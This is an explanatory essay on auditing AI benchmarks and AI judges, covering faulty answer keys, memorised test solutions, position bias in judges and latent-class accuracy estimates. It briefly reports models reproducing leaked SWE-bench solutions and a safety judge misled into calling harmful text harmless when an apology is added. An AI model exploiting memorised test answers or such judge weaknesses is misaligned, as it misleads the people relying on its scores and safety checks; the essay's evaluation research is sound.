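In programming benchmarks, the answer key is usually a set of automated tests. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real bugs in open-source software. A model reads a description of the bug and changes the code, and succeeds only if the changed code passes tests it cannot see. OpenAI released this version in 2024, after three engineers independently reviewed each candidate task to remove unfair ones.

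OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a second audit. OpenAI selected the 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and had at least six experienced engineers review each one. They found serious faults in 59.4% of them:

- In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests were too narrow and insisted on details that a correct solution didn't need. One set of tests required a function called "get_annotation", a name that appeared nowhere in the task description.
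- In 18.8%, the tests were too wide and checked for things that the description never asked for. One description covered a single fault, but the tests came from a change that had fixed three.
- The other 5.1% had miscellaneous problems.

The tests therefore rejected many solutions that matched the task description. About 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the benchmark, are faulty. A model that solved every other task and none of these would score about 84%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, which left little room to show real improvement.

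A model can still pass an unfair test if it was trained on the original solution. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a new setting that the description did not ask for, and the model's written reasoning included information about the setting from a later version of the software. OpenAI also got GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview to reproduce details of some tasks or their solutions from memory. This also distorts rankings, because a model that has memorised the answers can outscore one that is better at programming. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark. The Decoder, a technology news site, pointed out that OpenAI may also have a strategic interest in retiring a test whose leaked answers could raise its rivals' scores. But OpenAI published its examples, so others can check them.

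### Finding models that match the mistakes

If a key contains systematic mistakes, stronger models may match it less often than weaker ones on the affected items. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, used this idea to search 20,986 questions from seven benchmarks, with answers from 114 models. Item response theory is a method from educational testing that estimates each test-taker's ability and each question's characteristics from the same set of answers. In their version, the probability that a model with ability θ matches the key is:

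P = c + (d − c) × σ(a(θ − b))

Here σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1, b is the difficulty of the question, and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. The probability runs from c for very weak models to d for very strong ones. Land and Bikel fitted the curve to each question twice, once with d fixed at 1 and once with d fixed at 0. They flagged the question if the second curve fitted better, because that meant stronger models were less likely to give the "correct" answer.

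Among the 200 most suspicious questions, 95% had wrong labels. In one, the answer labeled as better said that women are expected to take the lead in Japanese business meetings. Developers had copied other mistakes from older datasets without checking them. However, the 95% figure relies on verdicts by GPT-5.4, which combined the judgments of several strong models. If strong models share a misconception, they will reject a correct label, the method will flag it, and GPT-5.4 may well judge it wrong too.

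Land and Bikel then looked for models that agreed unusually often with the wrong labels. Their sample included six reward models, which are trained to score answers according to human preferences. One of these, Skywork-Reward V2, ranks highly on a leaderboard they audited. It agreed with 78% of the wrong labels they detected, compared with 38% for similar models. The 38% is low partly because the method flags questions on which capable models disagree with the answer key, but that doesn't explain why one reward model differs so much from the rest. It may have trained on data that overlapped with the benchmarks, or its developers may have tuned it towards them, and its answers alone aren't enough to tell which.

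### Why rechecking only the failures is unfair

Auditing a whole answer key takes a lot of work, so auditors concentrate on suspicious items, often the ones a model got "wrong", as in OpenAI's audit. This finds mistakes efficiently, but it distorts estimates of how accurate both the key and the model are.

If a yes/no test of 1,000 items has random errors in 10% of its labels, a model that is right 85% of the time will match 780 labels and score 78%. Of the 220 mismatches, 85 are label errors and 135 are model errors. The 780 matches include 15 items where the model and the label are both wrong. An auditor who rechecks only the 220 mismatches, and makes no mistakes, will correct 85 labels and raise the model's score to 86.5%. That is higher than the true 85% because the 15 wrong answers that matched wrong labels still count as correct.

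A second model of equal ability, whose mistakes are independent of the first's, gains less from the same corrections. It ends up with about 84%, so the audit creates a 2.5-point lead for the model whose failures the auditor checked. If a model copies every mistake in the key, it fails only on correctly labelled items, so this kind of audit will find no bad labels.

The share of wrong labels among those rechecked is also a misleading estimate for the whole set. In this example, 39% of the rechecked labels are wrong, but only 10% of all labels are. The Decoder mistakenly reported that at least 59.4% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified were flawed, when that figure applies only to the 138 tasks OpenAI audited. The flawed tasks in the audit make up at least 16.4% of the full 500, but this isn't an estimate for the whole benchmark either, because the audit didn't cover the other 362 tasks.

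Some researchers have compared suspicious items with others:

| Audit | Labels at fault among flagged items | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Northcutt and colleagues, ImageNet | 41.4% | 16.0% of unflagged photographs |
| *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026), human preferences between AI answers | 31.5% | 18.4% of randomly chosen pairs |

Checking only flagged labels can understate a dataset's error rate. Northcutt and colleagues first put ImageNet's error rate at about 6%, but the estimate rose to nearly 20% when experts also examined a sample of unflagged photographs. In more than half of the unflagged photographs counted as errors, however, both the given label and an alternative were appropriate.

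The number of labels counted as wrong also depends on who judges them. In the audit of human preferences, Gemini 3.1 Pro confirmed 191 errors. At least two of three AI models agreed on only 118 of the errors they examined, and all three agreed on 38.

Agreement among models is a weak reason to overrule an answer key. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), an audit of cybersecurity tests, flagged questions on which at least half the models chose the same answer and that answer differed from the key. A further check upheld the key on 65.4% of the flagged questions it covered and found a wrong label on 23.8%. The audit sensibly does not apply either figure to the benchmarks as a whole.

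To correct scores in both directions, auditors also have to check answers that were marked correct. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) cites UTBoost, which added tests to SWE-bench and exposed faulty solutions that the original tests had accepted. Auditors can also start from the benchmark instead of the models' answers. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) describes software that compares a benchmark's instructions, reference solutions and scoring code to find contradictions before any model is tested. Its main check uses a language model, which may itself miss errors, but the choice of items to check doesn't depend on which model failed them.

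### What an evaluation report should disclose

Readers can allow for these problems only if they know how the evaluator made and checked the answer key. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) derives a reporting checklist from a review of 52 papers. Under this checklist, evaluators should report how they defined a correct answer and how they validated the ground truth, including ambiguity, label quality and agreement between raters. They should also explain how they scored refusals and unreadable answers, and how they handled questions with several acceptable answers. If an AI judge did the scoring, they should name the model, give its prompt and report how they tested it.

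Few published results come with this much detail. Reuel and colleagues built a tool that collects reports automatically, and found that the median benchmark had 10.7% of the information they looked for. This figure may exaggerate the problem, because the tool had a detailed description for only 211 of the 635 benchmarks. The figure also measures only whether information is present, so a completed entry can still describe a poor answer key.

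The checklist's question about validation is broad. The audits above suggest some more specific things to report:

- What the labels record, what the evaluator wants to measure, and the evidence that connects them. A cost label needs this even if every bill is accurate.
- Who or what produced the labels, and whether any of the tested models, or a close relative, helped to write or correct them.
- How many labels auditors rechecked, how they chose them, and how many they found to be wrong or indeterminate.
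- Every model's score before and after the corrections, with a separate score for the items whose labels changed. A model that does well on the old labels and badly on the new ones may have learned the mistakes.
- Which version of the key produced each score, and how readers can report an error. Reuel and colleagues ask for both.

The recheck should include a random sample from the whole key, covering answers marked correct as well as those marked wrong. The sample needn't be large. If experts check 200 labels at random and find 20 wrong, the error rate for the whole key is probably between about 7% and 15%. This estimate is precise enough to show that a two-point lead on the benchmark could come entirely from bad labels.

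## Checking AI judges against human ratings

Many tasks have no answer key to audit, because nobody can list in advance every good summary of an article or every helpful reply to a customer. Developers therefore often use an AI judge, a language model that grades a single AI output, for example as "toxic" or "not toxic", or chooses the better of two.

Evaluators usually check an AI judge by comparing its ratings with people's. Several people rate each item in a test set, and the evaluator merges their ratings into one label, often by majority vote. The AI judge rates the same items, and its score is the share of labels it matches. If two out of three raters prefer reply A to reply B, the majority label is A, and a judge that chooses B is marked wrong even though one rater agreed with it. A judge that scores well may then rate thousands of outputs that no person reads. Websites may use its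 ratings to decide which comments to remove, and companies may use them to decide which model to release.

Checking an AI judge against human ratings makes sense only if the human labels are worth matching and each item has just one acceptable label. Both assumptions can fail, and a high score doesn't show whether they hold.

### Order, length and layout

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 language models as judges and collected about 541,000 judgments. They used three benchmarks in which the judge compares two answers. MT-Bench has 2,391 comparisons of chatbot answers, and its labels record which answer human experts preferred, or a tie. JudgeBench has 350 pairs, with labels for which answer is objectively correct. RewardBench has 2,981 pairs, each with a chosen answer and a rejected one.

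Norman and colleagues gave most of the judges the same items three to five times. On MT-Bench, Qwen 3 8B, a small model from Alibaba, gave its usual verdict 99.5% of the time, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash did so 99.4%. The researchers also presented each pair of answers in both orders. When the order changed, Qwen changed its verdict on 19% of MT-Bench items and 37% of JudgeBench items, and Gemini 2.5 Flash did so on 12% and 22%. Since these two judges almost never changed their verdicts when the order stayed the same, the order must account for nearly all of the changes.

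On JudgeBench, a judge whose choice depends on the order of the two answers is right in one order and wrong in the other. If Qwen always chooses one answer or the other, it can't be right more than about 82% of the time on average, even if it makes no other mistakes.

Norman and colleagues also report position bias, defined as the distance between 0.5 and the share of verdicts that go to the answer in the first position. It was 0.192 for Qwen and 0.125 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and they regard anything above 0.10 as severe. Both figures look too high. When a judge picks the same answer in both orders, it picks each position once, so the item adds nothing to the bias. Only items where the verdict changes can add to it, and even if all of them favour the same position, the bias is half their share of the total. For Qwen that is at most 0.095. The researchers may have reported the difference between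 the two positions' shares, which would be twice as large, or tied verdicts may have reduced the first position's share. Either way, the share of verdicts that changed is enough to show that order matters, and it is easier to interpret.

Some judges hardly have this problem. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro changed about 4% of their verdicts on MT-Bench and 2% on JudgeBench. Norman and colleagues switched off the models' reasoning as far as they could, so the weaker judges might do better in normal use. In tests for *LLM Judges Are Unreliable*, the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, found that models chose the second answer, "Response B", about 60% to 69% of the time. This could be due to its position or to the letter B.

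An evaluator can run every comparison in both orders and count a preference only if the judge picks the same answer both times. Repeating a comparison in the same order doesn't reveal position bias, because a judge that always chose the first answer would still be consistent.

Consistency also depends on the temperature, a setting that controls the randomness in a model's output. Norman and colleagues set it to zero. *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) measured how often AI judges contradict themselves across tasks. Citing this paper and an earlier study, Norman and colleagues report that judges repeat their verdicts more than 95% of the time at a temperature of zero, but sometimes only 70% of the time at a temperature of one. Lowering the temperature makes a judge more consistent but no better at telling good answers from bad ones.

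A judge may also favour longer answers, much as some Rorschach indexes rise with the number of answers a person gives. Earlier researchers had found substantial effects of length and style. But Norman and colleagues found a correlation below 0.011 between the judge's verdict and the difference in length between the two answers, for all 21 judges. With 2,391 comparisons, chance alone could easily produce a correlation of 0.02, so these values are indistinguishable from zero.

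That is good news, but it comes from one benchmark and one set of instructions, and Norman and colleagues warn against assuming that the problem has gone away. A correlation also doesn't control for quality. If the longer answers in a test set were worse, a judge could give them extra credit for length and its scores could still show no correlation with length.

A more direct test is to rewrite the same answer at a different length. In *Judge Reliability Harness*, Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026) describe software that does this, built at the research organisation RAND. It makes changes that shouldn't affect the score, such as rewording an answer or adding blank lines, and others that should, such as rewriting a good answer so that it breaks the rules. They tested four judges on four benchmarks, and none was reliable throughout. On two of the three benchmarks where they tested layout, changes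 to spacing and indentation reduced reliability more than rewording did.

This approach is attractive when the labels are in doubt, because adding blank lines to an essay shouldn't change its score, even if the evaluator doesn't know what that score should be. Dev and colleagues lost part of this advantage by comparing each verdict with the expected label instead of with the judge's own verdict on the original. Some apparent failures may therefore be ordinary disagreements with the label. This may be why the judges did worst on school essays marked from 1 to 6, where there are more ways to miss the label than on a yes/no question.

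The samples were also small, with ten original items for each of three benchmarks and 16 for the fourth, a set of records of AI agents at work. In one test, the software edited these records so that the agent broke a rule. Claude Opus 4.5 caught 11 of the 16 violations, and the other three judges caught 14 each. A difference of three items is too small to rank the judges, but it does justify a larger test.

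### Does chance explain the gap between agreement and kappa?

Norman and colleagues argue that raw agreement makes AI judges look far better than they are. On MT-Bench, Gemini 3.1 Pro matched 84.9% of the human labels, but its kappa, which corrects for the agreement expected by chance, was only 0.511. The two figures differed by 34 to 41 points for every judge, and they attribute the gap to this correction.

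The arithmetic doesn't support this. If both figures came from the same items, chance agreement would have to be 0.69. That could happen if one label made up about 80% of both the people's and the judge's answers, but Norman and colleagues describe the MT-Bench labels as balanced between the first answer, the second answer and a tie. With three equally common labels, chance agreement is about one in three, and an agreement of 0.849 would give a kappa of 0.77. With two equally common labels, chance agreement is 0.5 and kappa would be 0.70.

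Ties probably explain most of the gap. Norman and colleagues define raw agreement so that it leaves out the items that people called a tie, but they mention no such exclusion for kappa. Suppose people compare 1,000 pairs of answers, call 200 of them a tie, and split evenly on the rest. A judge never declares a tie, chooses each position half the time, and matches the people on 680 of the other 800 pairs:

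| | Without the ties | With the ties |
|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 85% | 68% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 50% | 40% |
| Kappa | 0.70 | 0.47 |

Comparing the 85% in the first column with the 0.47 in the second gives a gap of 38 points, almost exactly the average that Norman and colleagues found. Correcting for chance accounts for only 15 of those points. The other 23 arise because one figure ignores ties and the other counts them as failures.

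RewardBench can serve as a check because its labels include no ties. On this benchmark, Gemini 3.1 Pro has an agreement of 0.956 and a kappa of 0.898, close to the kappa of 0.912 that a chance agreement of 0.5 would give.

Norman and colleagues' advice to report kappa is still sound, but an evaluator should calculate both figures from the same items and say how many were ties. Whether a judge should be penalized for never declaring a tie depends on its purpose. It may not matter if a company only wants to know which of two models people like better overall. But if a tie means that two medical answers are equally safe, a judge that always picks a winner will report differences that don't exist.

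### Matching preferences and recognising correct answers

The same experiment contains better evidence that agreement with people can mislead. MT-Bench and JudgeBench use different kinds of labels, and judges that look almost identical on one can be far apart on the other:

| Judge | Matches people's preferences on MT-Bench, ties left out | Chooses the correct answer on JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|
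| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.9% | 96.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.8% | 95.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84.1% | 66.4% |
| GPT-4o | 83.2% | 66.7% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 82.8% | 86.8% |

Random guessing would score 50% on JudgeBench. Llama 3.3 70B is much closer to that than Gemini 3.1 Pro is, yet the two look equally good on MT-Bench alone. Ranked by kappa, Llama falls from fifth on MT-Bench to 20th on JudgeBench, and MiniMax M2.7 rises from 17th to fifth.

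This is partly because the judges' kappas are so close together on MT-Bench. All 21 lie between 0.376 and 0.511, so a tiny difference can move a judge several places in the ranking. On JudgeBench, the same judges range from 0.271 to 0.875. JudgeBench is also harder, and weak judges may have more trouble comparing answers about mathematics or code.

The bunching of the judges' scores may be a sign of poor labels. No judge matched more than about 85% of the preferences, although some judges were right more than 95% of the time on harder questions. Random variation in people's preferences would cap the scores and narrow the gaps between judges, as random label errors do. Norman and colleagues recommend testing each judge on at least two benchmarks, one based on preferences and one based on correctness.

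### Are the human ratings valid?

*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) argues that the human ratings used to check an AI judge may be no better established than the judge. Researchers usually support a judge by showing that its scores correlate with people's ratings. Psychologists call this convergent validity, and it is evidence for the judge only if the ratings validly measure the same quality. Otherwise the judge may reproduce a bad measure, just as a program could reproduce clinicians' unproven verdicts on a personality test.

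There is reason to doubt many of these ratings. Chehbouni and colleagues cite a review of twenty years of studies in which people rated computer-generated text. The researchers had no shared practice, and they often didn't define the quality they were studying or gave raters vague instructions without examples. In separate interviews, people who work on systems that generate text said they reused test sets others had built for different tasks and were unsure what expertise raters needed.

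SummEval, a widely used set of rated news summaries, shows how easily the comparison goes wrong. Its creators asked people to rate fluency, defined as whether the individual sentences were well written and grammatical. The raters saw five summaries side by side and scored each from 1 to 5. Chehbouni and colleagues then looked at three papers that had used these ratings to test AI judges:

- One told the judge to consider spelling, punctuation and word choice as well, and to score from 1 to 3.
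- Another used the original definition but labelled the bottom of the scale "disfluency", a word for a speech problem. It tried scales of 1 to 5 and 1 to 100.
- A third gave no definition of fluency, and asked either which of two summaries was more fluent or for a score from 1 to 10.

If one of these judges disagrees with the human ratings, it may be a bad judge or it may have measured something else. Even when they agree, the evaluator doesn't know whether both measured fluency or something that usually goes with it. Chehbouni and colleagues cite research in which language models confused fluency with relevance and applied their own definition of a criterion instead of the one in the instructions. Such a judge could agree well with people on ordinary summaries, because good writers tend to be both fluent and relevant, but fail on a fluent summary of the wrong article.

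Safety judges, which check whether a request or a reply is harmful, have shown the same weakness. In one study that Chehbouni and colleagues describe, adding an apology to harmful material could lead a judge to classify it as harmless. Refusals of harmful requests often contain apologies, so a judge that relied on apologies could score well on an ordinary test set. To find the fault, an evaluator would have to test the judge on harmful replies that apologise.

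*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* supports its argument with examples but doesn't estimate how many sets of human ratings are bad. Its objection is also weaker when the evaluator wants to predict people's opinions. If a company wants to know which replies its customers will like, the AI judge should match those customers' preferences. The objection applies fully when the label is supposed to record something else, such as whether a medical answer is true, and raters had no reliable way to tell.

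### Judges that miss the bad answers

Even with good labels, a single overall figure can hide the errors that matter. *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 language models on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students. The models wrote comments to help the students fix their programs, and human experts checked the comments from six of the models. Jain and colleagues had added five of those six to an existing dataset, and checking the comments from those five took about 200 hours. A comment was invalid if it made a wrong suggestion or referred to code that wasn't in the program.

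All 14 models then acted as judges of the comments. Most approved more than 96% of the valid comments, but they typically caught fewer than 25% of the invalid ones. Only about 7.5% of the comments were invalid, so the judges looked accurate anyway. Here are the results for a judge at the edge of this typical range, for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which caught the most invalid comments, and for an imaginary judge that approves everything:

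| Judge | Valid comments approved | Invalid comments caught | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 100% | 0% | 92.5% | 0 |
| Typical | 96% | 25% | 91% | 0.24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.8% | 53.5% | 82% | 0.22 |

The judge that flags nothing ranks first by raw agreement, and the judge that catches the most invalid comments ranks last. Kappa gives the judge that flags nothing a low score, but it rates the other two about the same, even though one catches more than twice as many invalid comments as the other. An evaluator should therefore report the two rates separately. A teacher who reads every flagged comment might prefer Gemini 2.5 Pro, despite its false alarms, because an unflagged mistake goes straight to a student.

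Asking more judges doesn't solve the problem if they all tend to approve. When Jain and colleagues took a majority vote among the 14, it caught only 19.2% of the invalid comments. A veto, which rejected any comment that at least four judges voted against, raised this to only 30.9%, while still approving 95.5% of the valid comments. They needed human labels to find that four was the best number. Evaluators who know how often a judge makes each kind of error can also correct its overall estimate, as the next section explains.

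The experiment covers one subject, and all its judges date from 2025 or earlier, so newer models may catch more. When bad outputs are rare, an evaluator can add more of them to the test set and score the judge on them separately.

### Items with more than one reasonable label

In the cases so far, each item has had one right answer, even though its label might be wrong. But the comment "you people are unbelievable" could be an insult or a compliment, and a rater who sees it without the rest of the conversation may think that "toxic" and "not toxic" are both reasonable. This differs from a disagreement between two raters, because a single rater accepts both labels.

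*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens to such items. Most rating tasks use forced choice, where the rater must pick exactly one label. The alternative is to let raters tick every label they consider reasonable. Guerdan and colleagues call the ticked labels a response set. A yes/no question has three possible response sets: yes only, no only, or both.

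They treat an observed set of forced choices as the result of three things. Raters may really differ about which labels are reasonable. Some of them make mistakes, for example by misreading the item. And a rater who accepts more than one label has to settle on one. In symbols:

O = F × E × θ

Here θ is the share of raters whose considered view corresponds to each response set. E contains the probabilities that a mistake turns one response set into another, and F contains the probabilities that a rater with a given response set picks each label. O is the share of raters who pick each label, the only one of these quantities that an ordinary rating study records.

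Suppose 35% of raters call a comment toxic and 65% call it not toxic. At least three different situations could produce this result:

| | Accept only "toxic" | Accept only "not toxic" | Accept both | Mistakes | Observed "toxic" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real differences | 35% | 65% | 0% | None | 35% |
| Forced choice | 20% | 50% | 30% | None | 35% |
| Rater error | 25% | 75% | 0% | One rating in five | 35% |

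In the second row, 20% of raters accept only "toxic", and half of the 30% who accept both labels also pick it, for a total of 35%. In the third row, 25% of raters consider the comment toxic, but one rating in five is the opposite of what the rater meant. The "toxic" ratings therefore come from 20% of raters who meant to pick that label and 15% who didn't, which also totals 35%.

The share of raters who accept "toxic" as a reasonable label is therefore 35%, 50% or 25%, and we can't tell which from the forced choices. A website that removes comments if at least half of the raters could reasonably call them toxic should remove this one in the second situation and leave it up in the other two. Guerdan and colleagues prove that even when raters make no mistakes, forced choices don't determine the response sets unless the instructions tell raters what to do when several labels seem right.

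Forcing raters to choose one label can also make checks of AI judges misleading. For example, the raters and an AI judge may all accept both "toxic" and "not toxic" for a comment, but when forced to choose, the raters mostly pick "not toxic" and the judge picks "toxic". The usual procedure marks the judge wrong, although it accepts the same labels as the raters. The same procedure gives full marks to a second judge that would never accept "toxic". If this happens often, the evaluator will choose the second judge, and the website will leave up comments that its own raters thought it could reasonably remove.

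### How much forced choice affected the choice of judge

Guerdan and colleagues tested this on 11 rating tasks, which covered qualities such as relevance, factual consistency and toxicity. They asked each AI judge about every item ten times with forced choice and ten times with response sets. The judges differed widely in how often they would have accepted a second answer besides the one they chose. In the toxicity task, when GPT-3.5 Turbo answered "not toxic", it would also have accepted "toxic" about 4% of the time, compared with 44% for Mistral Small.

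They then chose the best judge in two ways. The conventional way was to pick the judge whose forced choices best matched people's. The other was to compare the share of raters who accept each label with the share of the judge's answers that accept it, add up the squared differences, and pick the judge with the lowest total. If 50% of people accept "toxic" and 80% accept "not toxic", and a judge's figures are 60% and 70%, its total is 0.1² + 0.1², or 0.02. Finally, they checked how well each chosen judge did two practical jobs, deciding what to filter out and estimating how common a property is.

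The conventional method sometimes led to a poor choice of judge. In the toxicity task, it ranked Claude 3.5 Sonnet first and Mistral Small seventh out of eight, but Mistral Small's filtering decisions were closer than Claude's to those implied by people's response sets. In the published version by Guerdan and colleagues, which covers nine models, the judge chosen conventionally performed up to 31% worse than the one chosen with response sets. An earlier draft gave a figure of about 34% for the toxicity task.

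The 31% figure is the worst case, and it depends on how often people are assumed to have had a second acceptable answer in mind. The existing datasets contained only people's forced choices, not their response sets, so Guerdan and colleagues tried a range of assumptions, using the AI judges' own rates as a guide to what was plausible. If people rarely have a second acceptable answer, the loss is smaller, but it doesn't always disappear, because the judges' forced choices still leave out their second answers. The experiment shows that forced choice can lead evaluators to pick the wrong judge, but measuring how often this happens would require response sets from real people.

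The same assumption strongly affects estimates of how much toxic material a system produces. In the earlier draft, Guerdan and colleagues counted an output as toxic if at least half of the raters would accept that label. When they assumed that 5% of "not toxic" answers came from raters who would also have accepted "toxic", the estimated share of toxic outputs doubled.

The cheapest remedy is to write better instructions. An evaluator can add a "maybe" option and tell raters to use it whenever both "yes" and "no" seem reasonable, or add a "tie" option when raters compare two answers. If this isn't practical, raters can tick every label they accept. That takes more thought and may cost more, but the evaluator doesn't have to redo a whole dataset. In the experiments, collecting both a single label and all acceptable labels for 100 items was enough to estimate how raters settle on one label,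 and the judges chosen with that estimate were almost as good as those chosen with complete response sets.

When only forced-choice ratings are available, Guerdan and colleagues recommend keeping the whole spread of ratings instead of the majority label. An item on which raters split 51 to 49 would count differently from one on which they all agreed. But the spread can't distinguish the three situations in the table above.

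### When the disagreement is a mistake

An evaluator who treats every disagreement between raters as a sign that several labels are reasonable will excuse plain errors. Suppose raters check whether a summary agrees with an article, and the summary gives the wrong year for an election. Any rater who labels it "consistent" has missed the error. If each of five raters independently has a 20% chance of missing it, there is a 67% chance that at least one of them does. An evaluator who accepts any label that a rater chose would then mark an AI judge that never checks dates as correct on about two-thirds of such summaries.

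Requiring at least three of the five raters to accept a label reduces that figure to about 6%, but it also discards reasonable minority views. If only one rater speaks the dialect a comment is written in, she may be the only one who realises it is friendly, and the other four will outvote her. The vote count doesn't show whether a dissenting rater made a mistake or knew something the others didn't.

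Response sets don't remove the problem of rater error. A careless rater can tick a wrong label as easily as they can choose one under forced choice, and a rater who ticks every label will always include the right answer. Guerdan and colleagues include rater error in their mathematics for this reason, but their main experiments leave it out to isolate the effect of forced choice. They also acknowledge that their model assumes some uniformity among raters, which may not hold in practice.

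Asking raters for their reasons is a better way to tell mistakes from differences in interpretation. A rater who overlooked an incorrect year will usually change her answer when someone points it out, whereas a rater who understands "toxic" differently will not. Baig and colleagues did something similar by having safety researchers discuss their disagreements in pairs. The evaluator has to make sure that raters change their answers because they learned a fact, not because a more confident colleague pressed them. It helps to show them the relevant passage without saying how anyone else voted.

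Evaluators can also estimate the raters' error rate directly by mixing in items whose answer nobody would dispute, such as a summary that names the wrong country. If raters accept a plainly wrong label on 8% of these items, some of the disagreement on the other items is probably due to carelessness too. The error rate on those other items may be higher than 8%, because subtle mistakes are easier to overlook than obvious ones.

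## Estimating accuracy without a trusted answer key

Planted items with indisputable answers can expose careless raters, but evaluators also need to know how accurate judgments are on hard items that have no trusted label. Statisticians and economists have devised several ways to estimate this. Each replaces the missing answer key with an assumption, and some assumptions are much safer than others.

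### Inferring the truth from agreement

A latent-class model treats the right answer to each item as a hidden variable and estimates the error rates that would produce the observed pattern of agreement between raters. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, developed a version for medical records, where several observers may record different answers for the same patient. Their procedure starts with a guess at each answer, such as the majority vote, and calculates how often each observer departs from the guesses. It then updates the guesses, giving more weight to the observers who departed from them less often, and repeats both steps until the estimates settle.

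With three raters and yes/no questions, the arithmetic is short enough to do by hand. Let a rater's skill be twice their accuracy minus one, so that a perfect rater has a skill of 1 and a coin toss has a skill of 0. If each rater is equally likely to be wrong on a true "yes" and a true "no", and the raters' errors are independent, then for any two raters:

2 × agreement − 1 = skill of the first × skill of the second

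Suppose A and B agree on 74% of items, A and C on 66%, and B and C on 62%. The pairwise products of their skills are then 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. A's skill squared is 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24, or 0.64, so A's skill is 0.8 and A's accuracy is 90%. The same calculation gives an accuracy of 80% for B and 70% for C.

Accuracies of 10%, 20% and 30% would produce exactly the same agreement, so the evaluator has to assume that the raters are right more often than not. That is usually safe. The assumption of independence is much riskier. It means that once the right answer to an item is fixed, a mistake by A makes a mistake by B no more likely. Suppose instead that A and B learned from the same faulty textbook. Each is right 70% of the time, and they agree on 90% of items because they make mostly the same mistakes. C is right 90% of the time and makes independent mistakes, so C agrees with each of them on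 66% of items. The formula now gives:

| Rater | True accuracy | Estimated accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 95% |
| B | 70% | 95% |
| C | 90% | 68% |

The best rater comes last because, under the formula, A and B can agree this closely only if both are usually right. Checking how well the model fits wouldn't reveal the error, because the wrong estimates reproduce all three agreement rates exactly.

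### Two tests in two populations

Results from two raters on one population don't provide enough information to estimate both the prevalence of a condition and each rater's two error rates. The results form a four-cell table with three independent frequencies, but there are five unknowns. Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, showed that adding a second population with a different prevalence solves the problem. There are then six frequencies and six unknowns, provided that each rater has the same error rates in both populations and that the raters' errors are independent.

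Hui and Walter tried this on two tuberculosis tests, using 555 people from a school district in the southern United States and 1,322 from a sanatorium study in Missouri. The model put the prevalence at 2.7% in the first group and 71.7% in the second, and estimated that the tests missed 3.4% and 3.1% of cases. Among 362 patients with tuberculosis confirmed by laboratory culture, the tests missed 3.0% and 3.3%. The agreement is good, but these patients came from the same sanatorium study, and the comparison doesn't test for false positives. The agreement is also a little lucky, because Hui and Walter thought independence reasonable for tests that work in unrelated ways, such as an X-ray and a blood test, but both of their tests look for a skin reaction on the arm.

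Software classifiers can take the place of the medical tests. *Online Performance Estimation with Unlabeled Data* (2024) did this with breast cancer data and recovered the classifiers' error rates, but the true prevalence fell outside the estimated range in both populations.

### Why the estimates tend to flatter

*When Do Latent Class Models Overstate Accuracy for Binary Classifiers?* (Spencer, 2008) collects cases in which researchers could compare a latent-class estimate with a gold standard. In one case, 666 people took three hearing tests. The latent-class estimate of the first test's false-positive rate was 13%, but the rate measured against the gold standard was 40%.

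In another case, researchers asked 954 University of Maryland graduates, in three different ways, whether they had ever received a bad grade. According to the model, only 2% of those who had received a D or an F failed to report it on the first question, but the university's records showed that 26% did. This difference can arise because someone who has forgotten a bad grade, or would rather not mention it, will probably give the same answer however the question is worded. The model's hidden variable was therefore closer to whether graduates would admit to a bad grade than to whether they had received one.

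Building on a 1988 result, Spencer shows that this bias is predictable. Under fairly general conditions, the model's hidden classes are in effect the ones that minimize the raters' error rates. If those classes differ from the true ones, the raters look more accurate than they are.

Some applications have no gold standard to reveal the problem. Two researchers applied Hui and Walter's method to 411 American trials for burglary and car theft in which both the judge and the jury had given a verdict. They estimated that judges voted to convict 0% of innocent defendants, with a standard error of 40 percentage points, and that juries acquitted 19% of guilty ones. Judges and juries hear the same witnesses, so a convincing liar can mislead both. Spencer also asks what the right verdict is when the defendant committed the crime but the prosecution failed to prove it, which the model does not settle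 even though it produces an error rate.

Evaluators can't rely on the data to reveal shared errors. In simulations based on real diagnostic studies, *Problems in detecting misfit of latent class models in diagnostic research* (Van Smeden, Oberski and colleagues, 2016) found that the usual tests of fit often miss serious violations of independence at typical sample sizes. *Latent Class Log‐Linear Models for Estimating Diagnostic Test Accuracy* (Okkaoglu, Welton and colleagues, 2026) found that modeling shared errors helps substantially when researchers know which tests share them, but that the calculations often fail to converge when the pattern is complex and unknown. *Insights into latent class analysis of diagnostic test performance* (Pepe and Janes, 2007) concludes that researchers must justify their assumptions about dependence from a clear definition of the disease and knowledge of how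 the tests work. Few people could offer a comparable justification for a panel of language models.

### Panels of AI judges

AI judges seem to share many mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs of answers from RewardBench. Each judge was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. A standard formula converts such a correlation into an effective number of independent judges:

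effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × average correlation)

For these three judges it is 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.56), or about 1.4. Their errors were evidently not independent, even though the judges came from three different companies.

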